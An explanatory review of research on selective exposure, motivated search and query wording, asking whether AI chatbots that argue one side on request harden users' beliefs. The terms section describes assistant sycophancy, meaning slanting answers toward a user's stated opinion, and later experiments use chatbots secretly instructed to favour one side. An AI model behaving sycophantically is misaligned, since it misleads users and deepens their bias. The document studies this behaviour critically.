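# Do AI assistants that argue any side on request deepen selective exposure?

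## What is selective exposure, and how strong was it before chatbots?

Selective exposure is the habit of choosing information that agrees with one's existing view more often than information that disagrees with it. Researchers have argued about it since the 1940s, first over newspapers and radio, later over cable television and social media. AI assistants raise the question again because they will write a case for almost any position in seconds, and another if the user wants more.

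A tenant who favours rent control, a legal limit on rents or on how fast they rise, might ask an assistant for the best arguments for it. She would get a page on displaced families, settled neighbourhoods and tenants' weak bargaining position. The answer may omit the common objection that rent limits discourage landlords from building and letting homes, because she did not ask for objections.

The worry is that a user asks for one side of an argument, the assistant supplies it, and the user's belief hardens, so their later searches become more one-sided and the cycle repeats. Any of these steps can fail. Users may mostly ask open questions, assistants may add the other side unasked, and readers may discount an argument they requested. The idea of such a cycle is older than chatbots, and the communication researcher Michael Slater called it a "spiral". *COVID-19 Echo Chambers*, a study of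 conservative and liberal news sources in the pandemic, cites ample evidence that political news people agree with polarises them, and some support for the idea that polarised people seek out such news.

### The terms

Selective avoidance means actively steering away from information that disagrees with one's beliefs. Selective exposure can occur without it, since a person can love her own side's newspaper and still read the other side's with interest. Confirmation bias is a wider term that covers how people weigh evidence as well as how they choose it. Typically they accept agreeing evidence at face value and look for faults in disagreeing evidence. Motivated search means looking for information in order to reach a desired conclusion. Entrenchment, the outcome at issue here, means a belief becoming more extreme, more certain or harder to revise. These changes can happen separately, so the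 tenant may grow surer of a moderate view without moving towards a stricter cap. Congruent information agrees with what a person already believed, and incongruent information disagrees with it.

Three more terms concern the conversation itself. A one-sided request explicitly tells the assistant to argue for one position, as in "Make the case for rent control." A narrow query is a question whose relevant answer covers only one side, such as "How does rent control protect tenants?", whether or not the tenant asking it meant to exclude the other. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user without being asked to. It might appear in response to "I'm sure rent control is right. Does it reduce the number of homes for rent?" The tenant's opinion has no bearing on the answer, but a sycophantic assistant would slant the answer towards it.

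An assistant that argues for rent control when asked is following an instruction, so fixing sycophancy could leave its responses to one-sided requests unchanged. A one-sided request also doesn't prove that the user is seeking comfort. A student who must defend rent control in a debate would make the same request, and so would a landlord's lawyer who wants to prepare for the opposing arguments.

### Sixty years of argument about a preference

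The classic explanation of selective exposure comes from the psychologist Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, the tension people feel when they hold two conflicting thoughts. *Not for All the Tea in China!*, a study of political ideology and avoidance, gives the example of a smoker who enjoys cigarettes and knows that they cause cancer. The smoker can ease the tension by quitting, disparaging the science, or deciding that a long life is overrated. Festinger added that people would also try to prevent the tension, by gathering information that supports a choice they have made and neglecting information that undermines it.

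Early tests seemed to support the idea of selective exposure. In a 1961 test, mothers said whether they thought heredity or environment mattered more to a child's development, then chose which of two speeches to hear. They overwhelmingly chose the one that supported their view.

Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed 14 research reports in 1965 and were not convinced that people prefer information they agree with. They accepted that audiences in ordinary life mostly meet agreeing information, but argued that this was largely because such information surrounds them, which they called de facto selectivity. For example, a union member hears union arguments at work whether or not she prefers them. *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* lists education, occupation and social ties among the incidental causes they had in mind. In laboratory experiments, where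 people could choose freely, the results went against the predicted preference about as often as they supported it. In *Selective Exposure to Information*, Sears and Freedman (1967) returned to whether people have any psychological preference for supportive information, and for some years many researchers believed that no such preference existed.

The distinction they drew matters for the tenant because an assistant isn't tied to her neighbourhood or workplace, and what she gets from it depends heavily on what she types. If most selectivity in the age of newspapers was de facto, people whose exposure once depended on their surroundings might be fairly open to opposing views when they choose for themselves.

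Opinion swung back in the mid-1980s, when reviews by John Cotton and Dieter Frey found considerable support for Festinger under particular conditions, such as strong commitment to a decision. Neither review estimated the overall size of the preference. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) did, by pooling 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. In the typical study, a person stated a view or made a decision, then picked from a list of article titles, half of which supported that view or decision and half of which contradicted it.

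Across the 300 groups in those studies, the average effect was d = 0.36 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39), where d is the difference between people's preference for congruent and for incongruent items, divided by the spread of those preferences. Hart and colleagues used a standard conversion to turn this into odds. Multiplying 0.36 by 1.81 gives 0.65, the natural logarithm of the odds, so the odds are about 1.92 to 1, or roughly 66 congruent choices in every 100. Dolores Albarracín, one of the co-authors, said in an interview with the University of Illinois that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

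The average hides a great deal of variation, and the conditions that moved it say more about chatbots than the average does.

| Condition | d where it was present | d in the contrasting condition |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tied to lasting values (contrast: not tied) | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Closed-minded participants (contrast: open-minded) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Low confidence in one's view (contrast: high) | 0.45 | 0.23 |
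| High-quality congruent information on offer (contrast: low-quality) | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Congruent information more useful for the task (contrast: incongruent more useful) | 0.54 | −0.39 |

The negative figure in the last row means that people preferred the other side's material when it served their purpose better. In the underlying studies, participants who expected to debate an issue looked for opposing arguments to prepare replies, while those who expected to write a supporting essay looked for support. Only 11 of the 300 groups were in a position like the debaters', so the exact size is uncertain, but the reversal fits the student with a debate on Thursday. People choose what to read partly by what they need it for, and a request for one side may come from the task.

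The row on confidence seems to conflict with the last step of the four-step claim. If the assistant's page makes the tenant surer of herself, and surer people show a weaker preference for agreement, her next search should be less one-sided. Groups that had just received supporting information before they chose also showed a weaker preference, 0.16 against 0.38 for groups that had received neither support nor challenge. But commitment to a view strengthened the preference, from 0.15 at low commitment to 0.43 at high commitment in the studies that compared levels directly. So the page may strengthen the cycle if it makes her more committed to her view, but slow it if it makes her more confident. The evidence on prior support is thin, because its effect disappeared in the studies that varied support directly. Laboratory sessions also last only an hour or so, which makes them weak evidence about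 habits built up over months.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the 0.36 figure to chatbots. University students made up 84 per cent of the groups, and the median study dates from 1981. The preference was larger on political issues (0.46) than on business decisions (0.20). More important, Hart and colleagues left out experiments in which people chose which questions to ask, reasoning that a question aimed at confirming a belief can still bring back a disconfirming answer. People mostly use assistants by asking questions, and the experiments on how they word those questions belong to a separate line of research.

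### Seeking agreement without fleeing challenge

People may choose more material that agrees with them because they like agreement or because they dislike challenge, and a study that makes them choose between agreeing and opposing material cannot show which. *Echo chambers online?* (Garrett, 2009) examined the two motives separately. In February and March 2005, Garrett recruited 727 readers of two partisan American news sites, AlterNet on the left and WorldNetDaily on the right. Each reader picked an issue, saw the headlines and opening lines of five current stories on it, and ticked as many as looked interesting, so choosing one story did not mean giving up another. They then rated how much support for their own opinion, and how much challenge to it, they expected in each story, on scales from 2 to 10.

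Each extra point of expected support raised the odds that a reader would tick a story by about 28 per cent. Each extra point of expected challenge lowered the odds by about 6 per cent, an effect too small to be statistically significant in a sample of this size. The logistic regression coefficients, which measure changes in the log odds, were 0.25 and −0.06. Once a reader opened a story, viewing time rose by roughly 9 per cent for each point of challenge the reader reported afterwards, compared with 2 per cent for each point of support.

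Garrett points out that people may spend longer reading opposing arguments to find flaws in them, so longer reading doesn't prove open-mindedness. Readers also rated the stories after selecting them, so some ratings may be justifications for choices they had already made. Still, three-fifths of these readers called themselves strong partisans, about three times the national share. If they barely avoided the other side, ordinary readers are unlikely to avoid it much more. Frey had reached a similar conclusion about the older experiments, but cautioned that many of them tested whether participants sought agreeable information before testing whether they avoided opposing information. By the second test, participants were becoming less selective.

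Garrett found these results reassuring, but only as long as news stories include more than one side. A reader who clicks on a story for the part they agree with usually gets some of the other side too. If a service guessed its users' politics and removed the opposing views, Garrett expected people's strong interest in agreement to outweigh their weaker interest in anything else. The page of arguments for rent control also leaves out the opposing side, but the tenant asked for it openly, so no software had to guess.

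### What people read outside the laboratory

Web-browsing records show how selective people are when no experimenter chooses their options. In *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, Guess (2021) measured Americans' online media use in 2015 and 2016 and found that most people across the political spectrum had fairly moderate media diets. Mainstream news sites and portals made up about a quarter of these diets. The distributions for Democrats and Republicans overlapped by nearly 65 per cent in 2015 and roughly 50 per cent in 2016, an election year. However, a small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted sites.

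In *Partisan Enclaves and Information Bazaars*, Tyler, Grimmer and Iyengar followed the daily browsing of about a thousand American adults during the 2016 campaign and found far more partisan news use than earlier studies had implied. Mangold, Schoch and Stier studied more than 7,000 people in six democracies for *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*. They called recent research inconclusive on how common it is for people to choose news that matches their views, and attributed this to measurement problems and differences between countries.

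Selective exposure looks stronger on television than on the web. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, linked viewing records to political data and estimated that about 15 per cent of Americans watch more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Those viewers largely stay loyal to one partisan channel. Yet more than half of the channels' audience consists of weak partisans, independents and people who lean towards the other party. Broockman and Kalla argue that such people start watching a channel for its non-political features and continue out of habit, which is close to what Freedman and Sears meant by de facto selectivity.

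Search engines are the nearest forerunner of AI assistants, because they also require the user to type something first. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) compared what Google showed people with what they did next. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the results pages they saw. It collected 105,327 pages from 276 people around the 2018 American elections and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. The researchers scored each news site from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did), then measured the gap in average scores between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

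The gap between the two camps was 0.062 in 2018 and 0.037 in 2020 in the results Google displayed, 0.106 and 0.096 in the results people followed, and 0.206 and 0.134 in all their news browsing, however they reached it. So the two camps saw nearly the same pages but followed somewhat different ones. After Robertson and colleagues controlled for query wording, though, only strong Republicans still followed noticeably different links from independents. The small differences in what Google displayed were at least partly due to what people typed and to demographic traits such as age.

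This is evidence against the "filter bubble", the idea that an algorithm quietly confines users to their own opinions. It also shows where an assistant could make a difference. Search users can see headlines from other sources before they click, but a user who asks an assistant for one side and gets only that side does not see them. It is unclear whether seeing those headlines would have mattered, since people can ignore them.

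### Does a change of news diet change minds?

None of these records can show whether one-sided reading hardens people's views, because people whose views are already hard may simply choose reading that agrees with them. *Persuading the Enemy*, an experimental study of partisan media, opens with the question of whether media choice causes polarisation or merely reflects it. To find out, a researcher has to change what some people read and compare them with others whose reading stayed the same.

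In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) describes an experiment on Facebook. In early 2018, 37,494 American users completed a survey, which ended by offering a random third of them up to four liberal outlets to follow, another third up to four conservative ones, and the rest none. About half of those who got an offer followed at least one outlet. Facebook's algorithm then showed them fewer posts from outlets that clashed with their politics than from outlets that matched them. People still visited the new outlets' websites, including those from the other side, which suggests that convenience determined much of the news they usually read.

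About two months later, 17,635 of them took a second survey. Levy found that affective polarisation, meaning hostility to the opposing party, was 0.03 standard deviations lower among people offered incongruent outlets than among those offered congruent ones. For people who followed an outlet because of the offer, the estimated difference was 0.06. On a 0-to-100 scale of warmth, the incongruent offer narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other by 0.58 degrees. Over the two decades to 2016, that gap had widened by between 3.83 and 10.52 degrees, depending on the survey sample. Levy found no effect on opinions about political issues and figures.

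When Levy compared each group with the people who had received no offer, the change seemed to come from the incongruent outlets, and extra congruent news added little. Levy advises caution about this comparison because people without an offer were more likely to return for the second survey. Still, the pattern makes sense if most participants already saw plenty of news they agreed with, since repeating familiar arguments may affect people less than introducing new ones.

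David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested much heavier exposure, according to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022). They found 763 regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel, who were willing to watch something else for at least an hour a week. These viewers averaged 14 hours a week of the channel's prime-time programmes. *Changing the channel*, in Yale Alumni Magazine, reports that 304 of them were offered $15 an hour to watch the rival channel CNN instead, and 459 were not. The paid viewers averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week from 31 August to 25 September 2020, and weekly quizzes checked that they were watching.

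The paid viewers stayed conservative, and their attitudes on climate change and race hardly changed. But compared with the unpaid group, they became more supportive of voting by mail, less inclined to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent mail ballots, and more critical of Donald Trump, then president. They also became more likely to agree that Fox would not cover a mistake by Trump. Their trust in Joe Biden and their opinion of CNN did not improve. Two months after the payments stopped, most had returned to Fox and their opinions had reverted.

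Broockman and Kalla attribute the shift to what each channel left out. During that month, Fox gave its viewers almost no information about how American infection rates compared with those of other countries, while CNN covered the pandemic's severity at length. This is filtered evidence, meaning evidence that someone has selected for the side it supports before it reaches a person. A channel can mislead its viewers even if every item it airs is true, because they never learn what was dropped. The page on rent control is also filtered, but the tenant asked for the selection, so she has reason to know that it took place.

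The return to old opinions can support either side of the argument about chatbots. It suggests that one-sided views need constant reinforcement, which an assistant can provide at any hour. It also suggests that a few weeks of unfamiliar news have little lasting effect once people go back to their usual sources. A single conversation with an assistant is far less exposure than 5.8 hours a week for nearly a month.

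Other experiments don't suggest that opposing news usually drives people further towards their own side. *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025), the published version of the Fox study, reports that participants learned about the subjects CNN covered and became more moderate on them. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, an experiment with 958 Americans, found few "boomerang" effects of this kind. Akbiyik, Bowles and colleagues (2023) got Turkish citizens to use news outlets from outside their own political camp for seven months, with varied effects on their attitudes.

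### Deeper than what?

Whether assistants deepen selective exposure depends on what they are compared with. If the tenant had typed "rent control" into a search engine instead, she would probably have seen results for and against it and clicked on the ones she liked. Compared with that search, an assistant that writes only the case in favour gives her none of the opposing side, so the four-step claim has some force.

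If she would otherwise have spent the evening with a tenants' campaign podcast, the assistant may be no more one-sided than her usual source. Unlike the podcast, it can also give her the case against rent control with one more prompt. Fox viewers had to change channels to get the other channel's facts, and in practice it took a payment of $15 an hour to get them to switch.

The easiest comparison to run is with no information at all. Many chatbot experiments use a no-chat control, a group that decides or reports its view without talking to an AI. Such an experiment can show that a one-sided conversation hardened people's beliefs, but not that it hardened them more than a search or a favourite channel would have. It also provides no evidence about people who would never have looked into rent control without the assistant. For a company deciding how its assistant should behave, the useful comparison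 is with the same user asking the same question of an assistant with a balanced default, which presents several positions on a contested question unless the user tells it otherwise.

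## Do people search for confirmation, or only word their questions narrowly?

A tenant who asks how rent control protects tenants may want to confirm that it does, or may ask about protection only because that is the idea she has in mind. She is likely to get the same answer either way. If she only worded her question narrowly, she would probably accept a broader answer, but if she wants a particular conclusion, she may skip the unwelcome part or ask again.

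### Wanting a conclusion

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished two goals that people bring to a question. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and use motivated search to get it.

Kunda found plenty of evidence that wanting a particular conclusion sways people's reasoning, but within limits. People reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. In one experiment, students who had come to think that introversion helps academic success rated themselves as less extraverted than other students rated themselves. Most were extraverts, though, and still said so, presumably because they remembered too many times when they had been outgoing. The people in Kunda's review mostly had to build their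 case from memory. An assistant that writes a plausible case for almost anything may loosen that limit.

Wanting a particular conclusion also affects when people stop looking. Decision Science News, in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, describes an experiment in which Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) told volunteers that a saliva test would check for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The test strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Volunteers who thought a change meant good health waited longer before accepting the result than those who thought it meant illness. In another of their experiments, volunteers judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. According to Decision Science News, they kept turning cards if they liked him, hoping to find something nice to say, and stopped after a few if they didn't.

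The tenant might do the same with an assistant, stopping if the first page is in favour of rent control but sending prompt after prompt if it is against it. An experiment that collects only one query from each person would miss this.

### Asking about the idea in mind

People can also miss the truth when they have no stake in the answer. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would say whether each fitted. Many guessed a rule such as "increasing by 2" and tried sets like 6, 8, 10. These always fitted, because the real rule was any three increasing numbers. Only a set that broke the guessed rule, such as 2, 4, 7, could have exposed the mistake, and participants tried few of those.

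People tend to test an idea by looking at cases where they expect it to hold. Wason described this as seeking confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, preferred to call it a positive test strategy, and showed that it is often the quickest way to discover an error.

Suppose that 10 foods out of 100 upset a woman's stomach. She suspects 10 foods and is right about 6, so her list includes 4 harmless foods and leaves out 4 harmful ones. If she eats a food on the list (a positive test), she has a 4 in 10 chance of finding a mistake. If she eats one of the other 90, the chance is 4 in 90. The positive test is nine times as likely to reveal a mistake. More generally, if her list has as many foods as are actually harmful, and p is the share of all foods that are harmful, the ratio is (1 − p)/p. Positive tests are therefore more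 likely to reveal a mistake whenever fewer than half of all foods are harmful.

This works because she can eat a suspect food and feel fine, which would count against her suspicion. Some questions are unlikely to turn up that kind of evidence. Mark Snyder and William Swann asked people to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert, and they tended to pick questions such as how the stranger would liven up a party. An introvert can answer that too, so the answer reveals little. Klayman and Ha attributed this to the uninformative questions, and cited later studies in which people mostly chose better ones, such as "Are you shy?"

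Queries about caffeine differ in the same way. The question "Is caffeine good for you?" can be answered no, but a search for "caffeine health benefits" will return a list of benefits, as it would for almost any food or drink. Positive testing becomes a problem when the tool follows the searcher's wording so closely that the answer can't contradict her.

Kunda thought the two habits might often be parts of one process. A person's wish may only determine the question she starts with, such as "Is my date nice?", and ordinary positive testing then turns up examples of niceness. Or the wish may also keep her asking slanted questions until she gets an answer she likes. Kunda could not tell from the evidence of the time which was right. If the first possibility is right, we can infer very little about a person's motive from a single query.

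### How beliefs get into search terms

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) gives the fullest evidence on wording, from 21 studies with 9,906 people. In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and bitcoin, and wrote the term they would type into Google to learn more. A rater who did not know the hypothesis scored the direction of each term from 1 to 7, and any term not scored at the midpoint counted as narrow. According to Scientific American's *How You Search the Internet Can Reinforce Your Beliefs*, one participant wrote "caffeine negative effects", while others wrote "benefits of caffeine".

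The share of narrow terms ran from 9 per cent on crime rates to 34 per cent on the economic effects of coronavirus, with caffeine at 25 per cent, so most people wrote a neutral term on every topic. The direction of the terms was only loosely related to people's prior beliefs, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. Even at 0.24, prior belief accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in direction. The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when 713 other people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

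Real searches look similar. Of 73 popular Google searches about caffeine, 26 per cent were narrow. In the weeks after the 2020 American presidential election, people in more Republican states were more likely to search for "Trump win" or "Trump won" rather than "Biden win" or "Biden won" (r = 0.53 across the states). State averages can't show what individual voters typed, and many of them presumably wanted a particular answer.

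In four of the studies, Leung and Urminsky asked people why they had chosen their search terms. Only 5 to 11 per cent said they were trying to confirm what they believed. Leaving those people out barely changed the results. In the food and drink study, for instance, the correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.31.

This favours positive testing over motivated search as the explanation, with two reservations. Kunda argued that people with a directional goal don't notice its influence and sincerely think they are being objective. If so, asking people about their motives will miss most of those who have such a goal. The topics also matter, since a tenant facing a rent increase has more at stake in the answer than someone wondering about coffee. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Oleg Urminsky said that he and Eugina Leung had picked topics on which they expected people to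 want full information, and that the answers would be quite different for hot-button political issues.

### What opposite searches do to belief

To measure the effect of the search results themselves, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", and then asked for their opinions. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have started with similar beliefs.

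The two groups ended with different beliefs on all six topics. The effect size (the gap between the groups' average beliefs divided by the spread of those beliefs) ranged from 0.29 for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. On caffeine, people who searched for benefits averaged 5.06 on a seven-point scale where higher meant more favourable. Those who searched for risks averaged 3.51, and a third group that searched for both averaged 4.43.

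An assigned search term might hint at the answer the researchers wanted. To check this, they gave each of 251 people one of the three caffeine terms but showed everyone the same mixed search results. The three groups' beliefs did not differ, so the difference in beliefs in the original experiment came from the search results.

In another study, which came closer to ordinary searching, 674 people each named a food or drink they were unsure about and wrote a search term. Leung and Urminsky had built a search engine that secretly replaced the term with one about health benefits or one about health risks. People who saw results about benefits rated the item 4.30 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw results about risks. The two groups found their results about equally useful.

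The effect also extended to behaviour. When 346 Dutch undergraduates searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home, 52 per cent of the benefits group took the caffeinated one, compared with 36 per cent of the risks group. They chose straight after reading, so the result doesn't show whether the search affected their later choices.

To test AI, Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people an answer from ChatGPT 3.5 to one of two opposite queries on four of the topics. The answers also mentioned the other side. The one on caffeine's benefits, for example, warned that too much could cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Beliefs still leaned in the direction of the query on all four topics, with effect sizes of 0.53 for petrol prices, 0.53 for crime rates and 0.50 for nuclear energy. Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that a brief caveat at the end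 is "not enough", since readers seem to respond to the overall weight of the answer.

The caveat may have helped somewhat, but no group read the answers without it, so the study didn't test its effect. ChatGPT's effect was much smaller than Google's on nuclear energy, almost identical on petrol prices and larger on crime. Because ChatGPT 3.5 is a very old model, the study is better evidence of how people read one-sided answers than of how one-sided today's answers are. Participants also read a finished answer and could not ask follow-up questions.

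### From assigned queries to people's own

Studies that assign queries exaggerate the everyday problem, because most people write neutral queries when they choose their own. In the study that best fits ordinary use, 751 people first said what they believed about caffeine and what they would search for. Half then searched Google with their own term, while the other half had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". Afterwards, everyone rated their beliefs again.

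Leung and Urminsky found that each extra point on the first belief rating predicted an extra 0.64 points on the second among people who used their own terms, and 0.55 points among those who used the broad term.

If two people start three points apart on the seven-point scale, the expected gap between them is 1.92 points (3 × 0.64) after their own searches and 1.65 points (3 × 0.55) after the broad search, which is 0.27 of a point smaller. Leung and Urminsky's direct test puts the difference between the slopes at 0.14 (P = 0.029), rather than the 0.09 that simple subtraction gives. With their estimate, the broad search would narrow the gap by an extra 0.42 of a point. By either figure, most of the gap that remained after people's own searches would also have remained after a broad one.

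The wording of the query matters even less than the comparison suggests. Leung and Urminsky estimated that 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7 per cent, passed through the direction of people's search terms. The rest reflects everything else that keeps a belief in place, including good reasons for holding it.

People's own searches also didn't push them further apart. The expected gap shrank from 3 points to 1.92, though some of that may be noise, since people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time. Narrow wording seems to have slowed people's movement toward agreement, which is a weaker effect than entrenching their views.

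### Second searches, reminders and broader answers

If people worded their searches narrowly by accident, they might notice and correct this when they searched again. A small study of 130 people found no sign that they did. Half of them searched for caffeine's health effects twice, and their final beliefs correlated with their initial ones at least as strongly as those of people who searched once (0.73 versus 0.58, a difference that could be due to chance).

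A reminder of the opposite search worked better. Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to search for caffeine's benefits or its risks, and asked them to consider how their beliefs might have differed had they used the opposite term. The two groups' beliefs were 1.67 points apart when the question came after they had reported them, but 0.87 points apart when it came before the search. The prompt therefore cut the gap roughly in half, although Tulane University's press release *The silent force behind online echo chambers?* says that such prompts had little effect. Unlike a general warning about bias, it also named the missing side. Kunda had described the same pattern in older experiments, where telling people to be objective did not improve their judgement of research they disliked, but asking how they would have judged the opposite findings removed the bias.

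Leung and Urminsky then changed the tools instead of trying to change how users behaved. In one study, 333 people wrote their own caffeine queries, and a custom search engine showed them results for that query, for caffeine's benefits, for its risks, or for both. People shown both ended up with views between those of the benefits and risks groups. People shown results for their own queries ended up about as negative as the risks group. Google's results for the popular caffeine searches also leaned negative, so the slant of a results page can come partly from what is on the web as well as from the user.

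Three more studies compared a narrower tool with a broader one. A higher average means a more favourable view of caffeine, or of how thinking changes with age.

| Tool and topic | People | Average belief, narrower results | Average belief, broader results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, ageing and thinking | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| Search engine alternating own-query and broad results, caffeine | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 |
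| Chatbot, ageing and mental ability | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 |

Both versions of the chatbot ran on ChatGPT and answered the user's own question in about 250 words. One had hidden instructions to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced view with pros and cons. Users rated the two about equally useful and relevant, which bears on whether a balanced default would annoy people.

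Leung and Urminsky describe these shifts as greater belief updating, but the averages alone don't show that people who disagreed moved closer together. If the broader answers contained more good news about ageing, everyone's rating could rise by half a point without narrowing the disagreement. The comparison of 0.64 with 0.55 directly tests whether the disagreement narrowed, and the effect was small.

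Results from Microsoft's Bing, then running on GPT-4, offer a further hint. Bing sometimes rewrote a slanted query before searching, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". Urminsky said that the effect disappeared on topics where Bing did this. On caffeine, where Bing did not reliably rebalance the query, the effect reappeared among 296 users. People also seem open to broader searches. In a survey of 101 people, 84 per cent were interested in a "Search Broadly" button, though people who say they are interested may not use it.

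Leung and Urminsky measured beliefs soon after a search, mostly on subjects where people had little reason to defend a view. They expect broader search results to have less effect on people with strong views. A tenant asking about rent control may be more likely to ask a slanted question than a coffee drinker asking about coffee, and less likely to change her mind because of the answer, whichever side it supports.

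## Do people use chatbots to hear their own side?

Leung and Urminsky mostly studied single searches. With an assistant, the tenant can also say what she thinks and ask for more of whatever she liked in its last answer. Doing either could make her questions more one-sided.

### The same documents through a search box and a chat window

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether people ask more one-sided questions when they use a chatbot than when they use web search. The evidence is early, since their chatbot ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4.

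In one study, 115 Americans each researched one of three questions: whether the government should provide universal health care, whether student debt should be easier to escape, or whether "sanctuary cities", which limit their help with federal immigration enforcement, should get federal money. Participants stated their view on a six-point scale with no midpoint, made at least three queries, and wrote an essay of 50 to 100 words. All the tools drew on the same 47 documents per question, with 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral. One group used an ordinary search page with titles and previews. Two other groups put their queries to GPT-4, which wrote neutral answers based on the documents, and one of these groups also got links to the sources.

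Sharma and colleagues' main measure was a confirmatory-query score, which is the percentage of a person's queries that leaned towards their existing view minus the percentage that leaned against it. Someone who makes three agreeing queries and two disagreeing ones scores 60 − 40 = 20 per cent. Five neutral queries give a score of zero.

The average score, the percentage of queries that agreed with the user's view minus the percentage that disagreed, was 1.5 with web search, 15.0 with chat, and 16.2 with chat and links. Chat users made about 3.5 queries each, so the difference was roughly half a query per person. Sharma and colleagues report that about 20 per cent of queries agreed with the user's view and 5 per cent disagreed, which fits the chat groups' scores. About three-quarters of queries therefore took neither side, but four in five of the rest took the user's side.

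Part of the gap between chat and search may arise because people wrote wordier, more expressive queries in chat. One participant complained that American colleges were greedy and overpriced before asking whether that was the real issue. A person who types "student loan forgiveness" into a search box may hold an equally strong opinion without showing it. The opinions people revealed made little difference in this study because the system stayed neutral, but they could matter a great deal with a sycophantic assistant.

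Search users make a second choice when they click. The web group opened an average of 4.48 congruent articles and 3.28 incongruent ones. Leaving out neutral articles, the same formula gives a score of about 15 per cent for those clicks (1.20 ÷ 7.76). This isn't strictly comparable with the query score, which counts neutral queries in its total. Still, chat may have shifted some selectivity from clicks to questions without making people much more selective overall. Chat users were selective in their reading too, spending 117 seconds on congruent answers and 79 on incongruent ones.

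The extra one-sidedness had little effect on what people concluded. Attitudes moved by less than a tenth of a point in all three groups. In the essays, the share of sentences supporting the writer's earlier view exceeded the share opposing it by about 35 percentage points, whichever tool the writer used.

Participants then read two new articles, one on each side, and rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale. They agreed more with the article that matched their own view, by 0.80 points in the search group and by 1.79 and 1.89 points in the two chat groups. The gap in trust was also wider in the chat groups, but only the chat group with links differed reliably from the search group. Sharma and colleagues count both results as signs of polarisation. They tested five such outcomes, which raises the odds that one would look significant by chance. The result for agreement (p = 0.002)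 would remain significant after a correction for this, but the result for trust (p = 0.03) would not.

Oddly, chat users reacted more strongly to the articles even though their attitudes hadn't changed. They may have become less receptive to opposing arguments without adopting a stronger position. Or the search users, who had just opened about three opposing articles each, may have been more willing to read another one fairly.

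Links to sources didn't help, probably because people rarely used them. Chat users who had links clicked fewer than one per session on average. Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) similarly found in *The Chat-Chamber Effect* that users of the older ChatGPT 3.5 could leave wrong answers unchecked when the answers fitted their existing beliefs.

### When the assistant takes the user's side

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues had 148 more people use a chat system that took a side. The system drew on neutral documents and documents favouring one position, and had hidden instructions to favour that position. They randomly assigned each person to a system that agreed or disagreed with them. They then compared these people with the 75 chat users from the first experiment, for a total of 223 participants (the paper's introduction gives 213).

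| Measure | System agreed with user | Neutral system | System opposed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory-query score | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Attitude shift towards earlier view (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Essay sentences for earlier view, minus those against | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Extra agreement with congruent article (five-point scale) | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |

An agreeing system raised the score from 15.6 to 42.9 per cent, about one more agreeing query per person. This bears directly on the last step of the four-step claim. Participants typed their first query before seeing any answer, so the agreeing and opposing groups should have started out alike. Almost all of the 31-point gap between them must therefore have come from later queries, where the gap would be around 40 points.

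According to the four-step claim, people's beliefs harden first and their questions narrow afterward. In this study, the questions narrowed although attitudes had hardly moved. The shift of 0.27 differed from the neutral group's with only marginal significance (p = 0.053). The scale may partly explain this, since someone who starts at either end can't become more extreme on it. But an answer that agrees with the user may also lead directly to another question that invites agreement, without any change of belief.

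Users seem to follow the assistant when it agrees with them and to keep to their own line of questioning when it doesn't. The simplest explanation, that people ask about whatever the last answer mentioned, seems to account for only part of this. One participant wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities. If the tenant's assistant starts with displaced families, she may well ask about them next. But if users only followed the conversation, the opposing system should have drawn their questions towards the other side and produced a negative score. Its score was 12.3 per cent, close to the neutral system's.

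The opposing system changed the essays, which leaned only 15.6 points towards the writer's earlier view. People used the material they were given, but it barely affected what they asked or believed.

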